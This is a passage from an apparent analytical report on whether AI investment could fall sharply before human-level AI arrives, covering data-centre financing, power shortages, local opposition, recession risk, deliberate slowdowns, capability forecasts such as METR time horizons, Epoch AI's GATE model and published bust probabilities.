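Developers often borrow against contracts in which an AI lab promises to rent a data centre for years. The lab may be able to pay only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or its investors keep adding money. TS Lombard concludes that slower growth in spending is enough to start trouble, even if spending doesn't fall. It compares this with American mortgages in the 2000s, when the crisis began once house prices stopped rising fast.

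Suppose a lab earns $5 billion in 2026 and expects its revenue to double every year. It agrees to pay $10 billion a year in rent for a data centre that opens in 2028, when it expects to earn $20 billion. If revenue grows by 50% a year instead, the lab earns $11.25 billion in 2028, and the rent takes nearly all of it. The lab's sales have more than doubled in two years, but it now needs new investors or a cheaper contract. Its accounts show little sign of the problem beforehand, because the rent doesn't count as a cost until the data centre opens.

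*Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reports a calculation by Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics that AI revenue from outside customers must rise tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned spending. TS Lombard puts the requirement at $2.5–3 trillion a year, about 14 times today's revenue. Over four years, a tenfold rise requires growth of 78% a year, and a 14-fold rise requires 93%. Redwood thinks the tenfold rise is possible, but only if AI displaces existing businesses and workers much faster than it does now.

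The research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028 and 40% for 2030, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). Its main reasons were slower growth in the labs' revenue in the third quarter and a shortage of financing, especially for projects not backed by a hyperscaler. It still expects the labs to earn more than most analysts expect.

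Accounts of the Bloomberg Intelligence forecast differ on the role of demand. Prior writes that the analysts didn't blame weaker demand. But 何 cites one of them, Mandeep Singh, as saying that accelerating demand was among the conditions that favoured expansion until mid-2026, and that almost all of these conditions have since weakened. Both accounts may be right, because demand can grow more slowly and still exceed supply.

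The labs' revenue may also depend on venture capital. TS Lombard says about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from 1% of their customers, mostly loss-making AI start-ups that depend on venture funding. If so, investors who lost confidence in AI would stop funding the labs and their biggest customers at the same time. But large profitable companies such as Uber also spend heavily on AI, and they could keep paying if venture funding fell.

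### Shortage of power

A finished data centre earns nothing until it has electricity, and in many places the grid can't supply it. Parekh reports that some utility regulators refuse to connect new projects unless they bring their own power. Developers who try have to wait because makers of gas turbines and electrical switchgear have long backlogs. Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, said that some projects in Wyoming fly in electricians from Denver, but he thought capital was a bigger obstacle.

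The investment firm Bernstein estimated in October that only about 35% of the planned American data centres were credible. Many of these plans never had funding or a customer, so dropping them won't reduce spending. SemiAnalysis counts more concrete delays to 5.8 gigawatts of capacity that developers had meant to bring online between mid-2027 and mid-2028. JPMorgan's forecast implies a cost of about $46 billion a gigawatt, or roughly $270 billion for the delayed sites. Even if the delays removed all of that from a single year's spending, the drop would equal 19% of what JPMorgan expects in 2027, and developers would presumably spend most of the money later.

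A shortage of power therefore limits how fast spending can rise but rarely makes it fall. It does more damage when a delay leads a customer to end a contract. Anthropic can withdraw from a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale if a large project in West Virginia runs late. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and planned nearly 500,000. The Telegraph reported in October that Microsoft had pulled out as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre, where the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s. Nscale said its relationship with Microsoft hadn't changed.

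### Local opposition to data centres

On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

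The votes are part of wider local opposition. More than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure this year, according to Financial Times research that Parekh cites. The regulatory data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or banned. A University of Pennsylvania poll found that over 60% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area.

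A town that rejects a data centre doesn't reduce worldwide spending if the developer builds it in another county or country. Parekh expects restrictions to delay construction and move it elsewhere. A ban in a large state would be more serious. Texas has many of the planned projects, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants a pause on new construction, according to a headline in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

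Oxford Economics thinks a nationwide pause is unlikely and that any federal law would take effect gradually. Forecasts for the largest companies have changed only slightly. Bloomberg Intelligence lowered its forecast of data centre spending by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon, partly because it expects tighter rules after the elections. Even if every hyperscaler spent 11% less than planned, spending would still rise in 2027.

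### A general recession

A recession could reduce several sources of AI funding at once. Companies would buy fewer advertisements, so Google and Meta would have less cash to invest in AI. Businesses would cut their software budgets, and lenders would avoid risky borrowers.

The main forecasts don't include a recession. Economists at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley expect the US economy to grow by 1.9–2.5% in 2027, after 2.6% this year, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026). But the Bank of America economists warn that a sudden collapse in AI investment would hurt share prices, consumer spending and jobs. The resulting recession could cut AI investment further.

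The strength of this loop depends on the size of the first fall. Redwood estimates that a 10% drop in AI investment would reduce US GDP by only about 0.1%. TS Lombard estimates that reversing the whole increase in technology spending since 2023 would reduce it by about 2%, enough for a mild recession. The US imports much of the equipment, so other countries would suffer part of the damage. Redwood expects growth next year to be about 3 percentage points lower in Taiwan and about 1 point lower in South Korea as AI investment slows. Construction already under way would also limit the damage, because developers have a reason to finish it as long as demand for AI holds up.

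The boom may also raise its own borrowing costs. Bank of America warns that if AI spending keeps growing rapidly, it could raise wages and inflation. Oxford Economics expects this to keep pressure on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to hold interest rates high. Investors expected the Fed to raise rates in December for the second time since September. Higher rates hurt neoclouds first, even while the economy is growing.

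### A deliberate slowdown

AI companies could also hold back because they think their systems are becoming dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and alignment work, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

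A company that has lost faith in AI cancels chip orders because it expects the chips to earn less than it once thought. Anthropic delayed its model because it expects AI to become more powerful. During the delay, it can use its computers to serve customers or run smaller experiments, and it must still pay the cloud companies what it promised them. A company can also choose when its pause ends. After investors leave, persuading them to return can take years, as it did after the railway and telecoms booms.

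The delay is also small. Even a company that stopped all its capital expenditure for six weeks would reduce its yearly total by only about 12%, and Anthropic didn't stop all of its capital expenditure. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

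A longer slowdown could still become a pullback, because the definition covers a fall in spending for any reason. Governments might, after a serious accident, impose a two-year halt on new AI data centres. TS Lombard cites a finding that about 55% of Americans want AI development to slow down and only 13% oppose this. Some news, such as the release of a model that could do most office work, would reassure investors but frighten regulators, so forecasters should estimate the odds of a government-imposed slowdown separately from the odds that investors lose faith.

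Caution can also reduce a lab's revenue. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September after poor results in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Its revenue stalled that autumn, though the weak reception of GPT-6.2 may explain that better. A lab that slows down alone for long may lose customers to its rivals and then find it harder to raise money.

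### What forecasters expect

Almost every forecast shows higher spending in 2027. They disagree more about 2028, and they measure different things, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Would it be a pullback? |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, in EconoTimes | Nine cloud companies spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, up from $957 billion | No |
| JPMorgan, in 文 | About $1.4 trillion in 2027, then quarterly growth near zero by early 2028 | No, a plateau |
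| Goldman Sachs, in 文 | Hyperscalers spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, up 50% | No |
| Entext, in 文 | Growth of about 25% in 2027 | No |
| Morgan Stanley, in 文 | Cloud companies' spending grows 12% in 2028 | No |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in 何 | Growth of about 40% in 2027 and 7–9% in 2028 | No |
| SemiAnalysis, in EconoTimes | Spending on AI chips reaches $758 billion in 2028 and $923 billion in 2030 | No |
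| Capital Economics, in Ma | Slower growth in 2027, then a fall of about 10% in 2028 | No, too small |
| TS Lombard's bust scenario, in 董 | The rise in US technology spending since 2023 fully reverses from early 2028 | Yes, if it lasts two years |

SemiAnalysis now expects 40% less spending in 2030 than it did before, but it still forecasts that spending will rise by about 10% a year from 2028.

Of these firms, only Capital Economics includes a fall in its main forecast. If two more falls of 10% followed, spending would be 27% below its peak, and it would take a fourth to pass the 30% threshold. Redwood thinks companies might spread a decline over several years, but she expects investment to settle at a sustainable pace.

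TS Lombard's scenario is far more severe. The firm puts the rise in US technology spending between 2023 and early 2028 at about 3% of GDP, or close to $1 trillion a year. Losing all of that would cut worldwide spending by much more than 30%. *AI economic scenarios*, from the investment firm Schroders, describes a similar "AI bust" in which companies shelve their plans and investment shrinks for two years, as it did after the dot-com boom. Both firms worked out what a bust would look like rather than predicting one, although TS Lombard considers early 2028 a likely date.

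A plateau in spending would make a fall more likely. If companies plan to raise spending by 50% and then spend 30% less than planned, they still spend 5% more than the year before. If they plan no increase, the same shortfall means spending falls by 30%. JPMorgan's forecast therefore implies more risk from 2028 onwards than in 2027. Much of the money that companies raise in 2027 is for projects in 2028, so spending at the start of that year has some protection. In China, Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres, and Tencent is weighing how to get more from its AI spending in 2028.

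### Why the spending could hold up

Redwood expects hyperscalers to keep spending heavily even after a decline because they want to stay ahead in a race where the winner may take most of the market. A company that cuts back alone saves money but may lose its best customers for good. The pressure to keep spending weakens if all the rivals face the same angry shareholders, because once one of them cuts, the others risk less by following.

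Redwood also argues that companies must replace equipment as it wears out. That will matter more in the 2030s than in 2028. If AI servers and storage last five years, replacing what companies bought in 2024 and 2025 will cost only about $153 billion in 2029 and $318 billion in 2030, based on IDC's figures. Spending could fall far below $1.4 trillion in either year and still cover those replacements.

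The hyperscalers' cash is a better reason for confidence. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that JPMorgan argued in June that the hyperscalers were profitable and the debt markets were holding up. Sales of AI debt collapsed within three months, but the hyperscalers' profits didn't. They could therefore keep building on a large scale without new lenders, though Alphabet's negative cash flow and Meta's plan to sell shares show that some of them already plan to spend more than they earn.

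Unmet demand also protects spending for a time. Microsoft still has more customers than it can serve, and the network equipment maker Cisco reports AI orders from governments and ordinary businesses as well as hyperscalers. But orders during a shortage can exaggerate demand. A buyer who needs 100 chips may order a total of 150 from several suppliers, hoping to get 100, then cancel the rest when supply improves. TS Lombard warns that a chip shortage could turn into a glut this way.

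The market analyst Ed Yardeni argues that today's obstacles are "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". Investors with less money will choose projects more carefully, and builders who have to wait for power can't overbuild as quickly. Revenue also gets more time to catch up. AI companies that earn $200 billion now would have to increase their revenue by 38% a year to reach the worked example's break-even level in six years, compared with 61% a year to reach it in four.

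Yardeni and TS Lombard draw opposite conclusions from slower growth. Yardeni's argument fits companies that can wait because they still have cash left after their building costs, such as Microsoft. TS Lombard's fits CoreWeave and the developers that owe fixed payments and need new money to make them. Hyperscalers do most of the spending, so Yardeni is probably right about the worldwide total unless the weaker companies' troubles spread to the hyperscalers. That would most likely happen through the AI labs. If OpenAI couldn't raise enough money to pay for its computing, the hyperscalers that supply it would lose revenue they had already built data centres to earn.

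## Whether human-level AI could arrive first

The narrow-payoff scenario fails if human-level AI arrives before investment falls. The later it arrives, the more likely a pullback is to come first. The historical starting point, a 30% chance of a pullback over five years, works out to about 7% a year. If human-level AI arrived at the end of 2027, the chance of a pullback before then would be about 7%, or less if the analysts who expect higher spending in 2027 are right. If it arrived at the end of 2039, the chance would be about 60%.

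### By 2030 or more slowly

In *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), Benjamin Todd argued that AI will either reach human level by around 2030 or begin to improve more slowly. AI companies have made rapid progress by using far more computing power and researchers each year, and they can't keep increasing either at that rate for long.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, by the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), puts the turning point between 2028 and 2032. Until now, the AI industry has grown partly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses. If that continues, AI will have such a large share of all three by 2032 that little will be left to take, and AI companies will have to wait for new chip factories and better chips. Spending faces a similar limit. AI capital expenditure is about 0.9% of world output and roughly doubled this year, and four more doublings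 would take it to 14% by 2030.

Shulman made a related argument in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Nobody knows how much computing power human-level AI needs, so Shulman spread his guesses over many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Researchers had increased the computing power behind their AI systems by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952, almost half of that since 2010. They were therefore moving through the possible amounts about four times as fast as before 2010, so each year had an unusually high chance of reaching the amount needed.

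By Shulman's figures, chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, budgets for large AI models doubled every six months, and better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result in under a year. Together, these trends doubled effective computing power at least 3.5 times a year, an increase of roughly one order of magnitude. Suppose human-level AI needs up to 12 more orders of magnitude, with each equally likely to be the last one needed. The chance of reaching it is then 8% in the first year and 33% over four years. If it has not arrived by then and budgets stop growing, better chips and algorithms add less than half an order of magnitude a year, and the chance of reaching it in the next year falls from 12.5% to under 6%.

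This argument implies that human-level AI is most likely to arrive close to the years when its funding is most at risk. Wiblin notes that the next scale-up might mean a single model that costs $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train, which is a lot to spend if investors aren't yet convinced that AI will replace human labour on a massive scale. Most analysts expect spending to grow much more slowly in 2028, so the fast growth could end two years before Todd's date.

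### What would break the argument

Progress could stay fast after 2030 if AI took over the research. Shulman told Patel that computing power per dollar had once risen a millionfold while the workforce needed to improve chips rose only 18-fold. That is 20 doublings of computing power for about four doublings of staff. If AI systems did the research, each doubling of computing power would roughly double the number of researchers, which would more than offset the growing difficulty of the work. The supply of human researchers would no longer limit progress, though other shortages still could.

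Shulman thought this loop would matter once AI raised researchers' productivity by 50–100%, well before AI could do everything a person can. Anthropic may already have reached that point. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, studied the company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts to a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone.

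Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of it.

Wiblin gives two reasons why AI may speed up research less than it seems. Much of an AI company's work isn't software engineering, so other tasks soon become the bottleneck. Improvements also get harder to find, so a company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace. These are good objections to measuring acceleration by how much code AI writes, but they are weaker against METR's estimate, which measures how fast the models improve.

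The argument could also fail if AI is limited by something other than computing power and staff. People improve quickly in a new job after seeing a few examples, whereas AI models mostly don't learn from their work this way. If nobody solves that problem, human-level AI might not arrive by 2030 even if computing power and staff grow as fast as ever.

Human-level AI could also arrive after progress slows. In the invented example, ten years of slow growth after the first four add another 38 percentage points to the chance of human-level AI. Someone who accepts Todd's argument can therefore still expect it in the 2030s, whether or not investment falls first.

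### The forecasts and their definitions

Forecasts of human-level AI now run from 2027 to 2050, but they are for different events. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project focus on a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other. All six forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

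They changed their minds mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November at under 4%. Their simple extrapolations now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a version of their full model adjusted to match METR's estimate gives February 2027. Several of these methods start from the same estimate for the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

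Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, provisionally puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). By minimal AGI he means roughly an AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), published by Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself until it beats any human expert, before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040.

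The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

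| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | AI does the cognitive things people can typically do | About 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
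| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050 |

This range partly reflects different definitions. Legg's event requires AI to match a typical person, while the broader event defined by Lifland and colleagues requires it to beat the best people. An AI that replaces AI researchers might still be unable to do an accountant's job. The need for robots may delay full automation, but none of the other events strictly requires them.

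The panel's definition also depends heavily on the word "every". AI might master 95 of 100 occupations by 2032 but the last five, perhaps ones that depend on long personal relationships, only in 2047. The panel's event would then happen in 2047, even though AI companies could have been selling to the other 95 occupations for 15 years.

But the panel's event requires less skill than Lifland and colleagues' broader one, so that difference should make its date earlier, not 20 years later. Erdil also gives a quite similar event a lower probability than Lifland and colleagues do, even with an extra year for it to happen. Most of the gap between the earliest and latest dates therefore seems to be real disagreement about the speed of progress. An important part of that disagreement is about what happens after AI automates AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to become skilled at nearly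 everything else within months, while someone who expects slow experiments or a shortage of chips to delay this will give much later dates. The panel also answered before METR published its study of Anthropic, so some members might give earlier dates now.

None of these events quite matches human-level AI as this report defines it. The panel's event comes closest, if "every" in its definition is changed to "virtually all". This report also requires that AI cost no more than people, which could delay the arrival of human-level AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of coding agents a day. That would buy 230 hours of skilled human work at $100 an hour, so the agents would have to do almost six weeks of one person's full-time work each day to be as cheap.

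### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known evidence for early dates comes from METR's time horizons. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 10-hour horizon may finish a 10-hour task in minutes.

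The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that continues, the longest horizon will reach a working month (167 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in autumn 2028.

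Many people had expected this growth to slow by now, for reasons Wiblin describes, drawing on the philosopher Toby Ord. More than two thirds of the gain from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, came from running them for longer on each problem, and there aren't enough chips to keep multiplying that time. Training them by trial and error was also inefficient, because a model might write hundreds of pages and the only feedback would be whether its final answer was right. Ord estimated that this might use computing power a million times less efficiently than training a model to predict the next word.

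Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so growth had not slowed by November. Wiblin suggests such predictions may fail because, although each method the labs have scaled up eventually gave smaller gains, they have so far always found another.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how uncertain the individual figures are. In January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached about 12 hours soon afterwards, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But METR had so few long tasks that the model's true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, which was fairly close to her original forecast, though the tasks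 had changed.

Errors like this have little effect on the projected date if the growth rate is right. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If they are 2.3 times too high, each milestone would arrive only about four months later than projected.

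Equal multiples aren't always equally hard, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it doesn't undermine the recent growth, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each multiple.

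A bigger problem is that real work may be much harder for AI than METR's tasks. According to Udinmwen, agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on that work is probably around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. If horizons for real work grew at the same rate as METR's, they would be about a year behind METR's.

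The gap is much wider when AI must succeed 80% of the time. Benchmarks implied that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks at that rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) put the central estimate for work inside OpenAI at about 12 minutes and the estimate for Google at about 9 minutes, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

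Some of the tasks inside these companies may have been impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse than it is. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. But his comparison matters for revenue, because an agent that fails one time in five needs a lot of checking, and customers will pay less for work if they have to check every piece of it.

### Mathematics and messy work

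AI's results in mathematics this autumn would have seemed very unlikely a few years ago. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Sophie Huiberts' *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) describes AI solutions to two big open problems in optimisation, the study of finding the best choice under constraints. November also brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI.

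AI can evidently solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics while the economy grows much as before. In 2021, by contrast, Christiano thought that AI probably wouldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis until the world economy was growing very fast.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. A lab can have a model attempt thousands of problems and reward it for each correct solution, without a person judging any of them. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics for this reason, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

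AI still does badly at some work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a METR test in which models designed new ways of evaluating AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in coding, progress is uneven. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve checking whether a model's training is going well, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

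AI is further behind in physical work, as Amazon's robot arms and the small market for humanoids show. Human-level AI as defined here doesn't need a body, so weak robots can't delay it, but they do limit what AI companies earn before it arrives.

### Whether AI will stay narrow

The strongest evidence that AI will stay useful only in narrow areas is that its skills have transferred poorly to new tasks. Wiblin says the new models that arrived in 2025 still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event, although many in the industry had hoped that training models on mathematics and code would make them good at everything else. Labs could make them better at such tasks only by training them on those tasks. If that remains true, AI may have to learn the economy's jobs one at a time, starting with those whose results a computer can check.

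However, that is a reason to expect AI to spread slowly rather than stop spreading. Labs can train AI on more kinds of work each year, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an AI "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and METR found AI weak at this kind of task.

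A permanent stall therefore looks unlikely, but the narrow-payoff scenario only requires AI to remain short of human level until investors lose patience, which could be as early as 2028. The chance that AI still can't do most of an office manager's weekly work by then is much higher than the chance that it never will.

Investors may also have to wait through years when capability rises faster than revenue. Suppose AI does part of a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half the work, the project finishes twice as fast, and if AI does 90%, it finishes ten times as fast. Automating the last tenth speeds the project up far more than automating the first half, because it no longer has to wait for people. Shulman made the general point that the stronger such bottlenecks are, the more of the economic return arrives only when AI is near full human level. Companies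 could therefore get quite close to human-level AI with disappointing sales, and funders would have to keep paying because of what they expected to come next.

### How beliefs about automation drive spending

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) models how the prospect of full automation affects investment. The model has three linked parts. Investment pays for chips and for research that improves chips and algorithms. The resulting computing power lets AI do a larger share of the world's tasks. AI then works alongside people to produce goods and services, and some of that output pays for more chips and research.

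The technical paper, *GATE*, gives a simple rule for the middle step. Between a starting level of training compute S and the level needed for full automation T, the share of tasks AI can do rises with the logarithm of the compute C:

share = initial share + (1 − initial share) × (log C − log S) ÷ (log T − log S)

If AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and automating all of them takes a million times more compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points to that share.

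In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. In the default version, the planner spends enormous sums long before AI produces much. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the best investment for 2025 in this version was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The main reason is that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year and full automation would let AI do much of their work, so even a very expensive effort to automate sooner could be worth it. This is the reverse of Cahn's argument, because the hope of full automation in the model justifies far more spending than any company proposes.

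An optional part of the model makes the planner unsure whether full automation is possible. The planner considers several paths that look identical until some level off, and rules out each path once events contradict it. Potlogea and Ho gave equal chances to full automation and to automation that stops at 30% of tasks. They also assumed that developers would receive only part of the benefit of their research. Together, these changes cut the initial investment from 24% to around 15% of world output.

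Doubt about full automation therefore reduces investment even while AI is improving on schedule. Actual spending is still far below even that 15%. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but GATE may be wrong. Its default version predicted 23% world economic growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. In the model, AI can replace people without robots, and there are no competing companies or market prices. Epoch AI says the results depend on GATE's assumptions and aren't Epoch's own forecasts. Erdil, who started the project, now gives 2040 as his median estimate for full automation.

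GATE also can't produce the narrow-payoff scenario. Its planner may think automation could stop at 30%, but in the model automation always passes that point, and the planner then becomes certain of full automation. In reality, AI could stall for several years, and investors could become steadily more pessimistic.

An invented calculation shows what might happen then. Suppose investors would spend $3 trillion a year if they were sure of full automation and $0.4 trillion if they were sure AI would stay narrow. If they think full automation has a 25% chance, and spend in proportion to their beliefs, they spend:

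25% × 3 + 75% × 0.4 = $1.05 trillion a year

If that chance falls to 10%, they spend $0.66 trillion, or 37% less. If that lasted two years, it would be a pullback, even if no customer had stopped paying for AI. Growth in narrow uses could prevent a pullback. If those uses had meanwhile become valuable enough to justify $0.6 trillion of spending by themselves, total spending would fall by only 20%, to $0.84 trillion.

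## Turning the evidence into a probability

Published estimates of the chance of an AI bust range from 5% to over 90%, partly because forecasters disagree about AI's prospects and partly because they answered different questions with different deadlines. Anyone estimating the chance of the narrow-payoff scenario has to choose one definition and then work out how likely a pullback is to come before human-level AI.

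### Published estimates

The highest figures come from Remmelt (2024), a member of an online forum. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt gave a chance of over 80% that within five years AI investment would fall sharply and AI share prices would crash, with both staying down for at least three months. Remmelt thought the industry couldn't keep investing more than $600 billion a year while revenue was relatively low and the major labs made no profit.

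Remmelt raised the estimate to over 90% in October 2024, returned it to 80% in November and cut it to 40% in February 2025, having underestimated how quickly technology leaders would gain influence over the US government. The estimate then rose in steps to 70%, because Microsoft had cancelled data centre deals, OpenAI's latest model had disappointed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek was undercutting American prices. The estimate for the same event had fallen 50 points in four months, which suggests that each figure has a wide margin of error.

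The 2023 essay *The prospect of an AI winter* gave the lowest estimate, a 5% chance by 2030 that yearly worldwide AI investment would fall by at least 50%. It predicted that AI systems would keep becoming more useful and profitable, giving investors little reason to leave. But it also mentions that corporate investment in AI fell by 49% between 2014 and 2015, which almost meets its definition of a winter, during what most people remember as a boom. Either such falls are more common than the 5% estimate implies, or corporate investment is a poor measure of a winter because a few large takeovers can move it.

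A reader replied that the dot-com bust would probably have counted too, even though internet use kept growing. The reader put the chance of such a fall in AI investment above 30%. The author accepted that the definition might be too broad but kept the original estimate.

Remmelt also made a bet with another forum member, Marcus, on a crash by the end of 2026. According to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash and receives $25,000 if there is one. At those odds, the bet breaks even on average if the chance of a crash is 5 ÷ 30, or 16.7%. The bet shows that Remmelt thought the chance was higher than that and Marcus thought it was lower, but not by how much.

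The bet defined a crash as at least two of three events: yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Both labs' revenues are many times their thresholds, so Remmelt has in effect lost. But revenue would have to fall much further to reach those thresholds than it would in a pullback. If Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion fell by half, it would still be four times the level in the bet.

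Prediction markets offer more recent figures. Their users trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price shows roughly how likely traders think it is. ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* lists a contract on Polymarket, where people bet real money, at 21% in early June 2026. Traders had exchanged about $2.3 million by then. On Manifold, which uses play money, *AI bubble pops in 2026?* stood at 45% in December 2025, and *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* stood at 39% in April 2026.

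The two Manifold markets define the bubble popping differently, so their prices don't necessarily conflict, even though a bubble that pops in 2026 has also popped before 2028. The first market requires only a sustained 20% fall in the shares of seven large technology companies, or a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 share index that major media blame on an AI bubble. The second requires a fall of at least 30% that lasts three months, and also requires at least three major news outlets to describe an AI crash or something equivalent. Opinions may also have changed between December and April.

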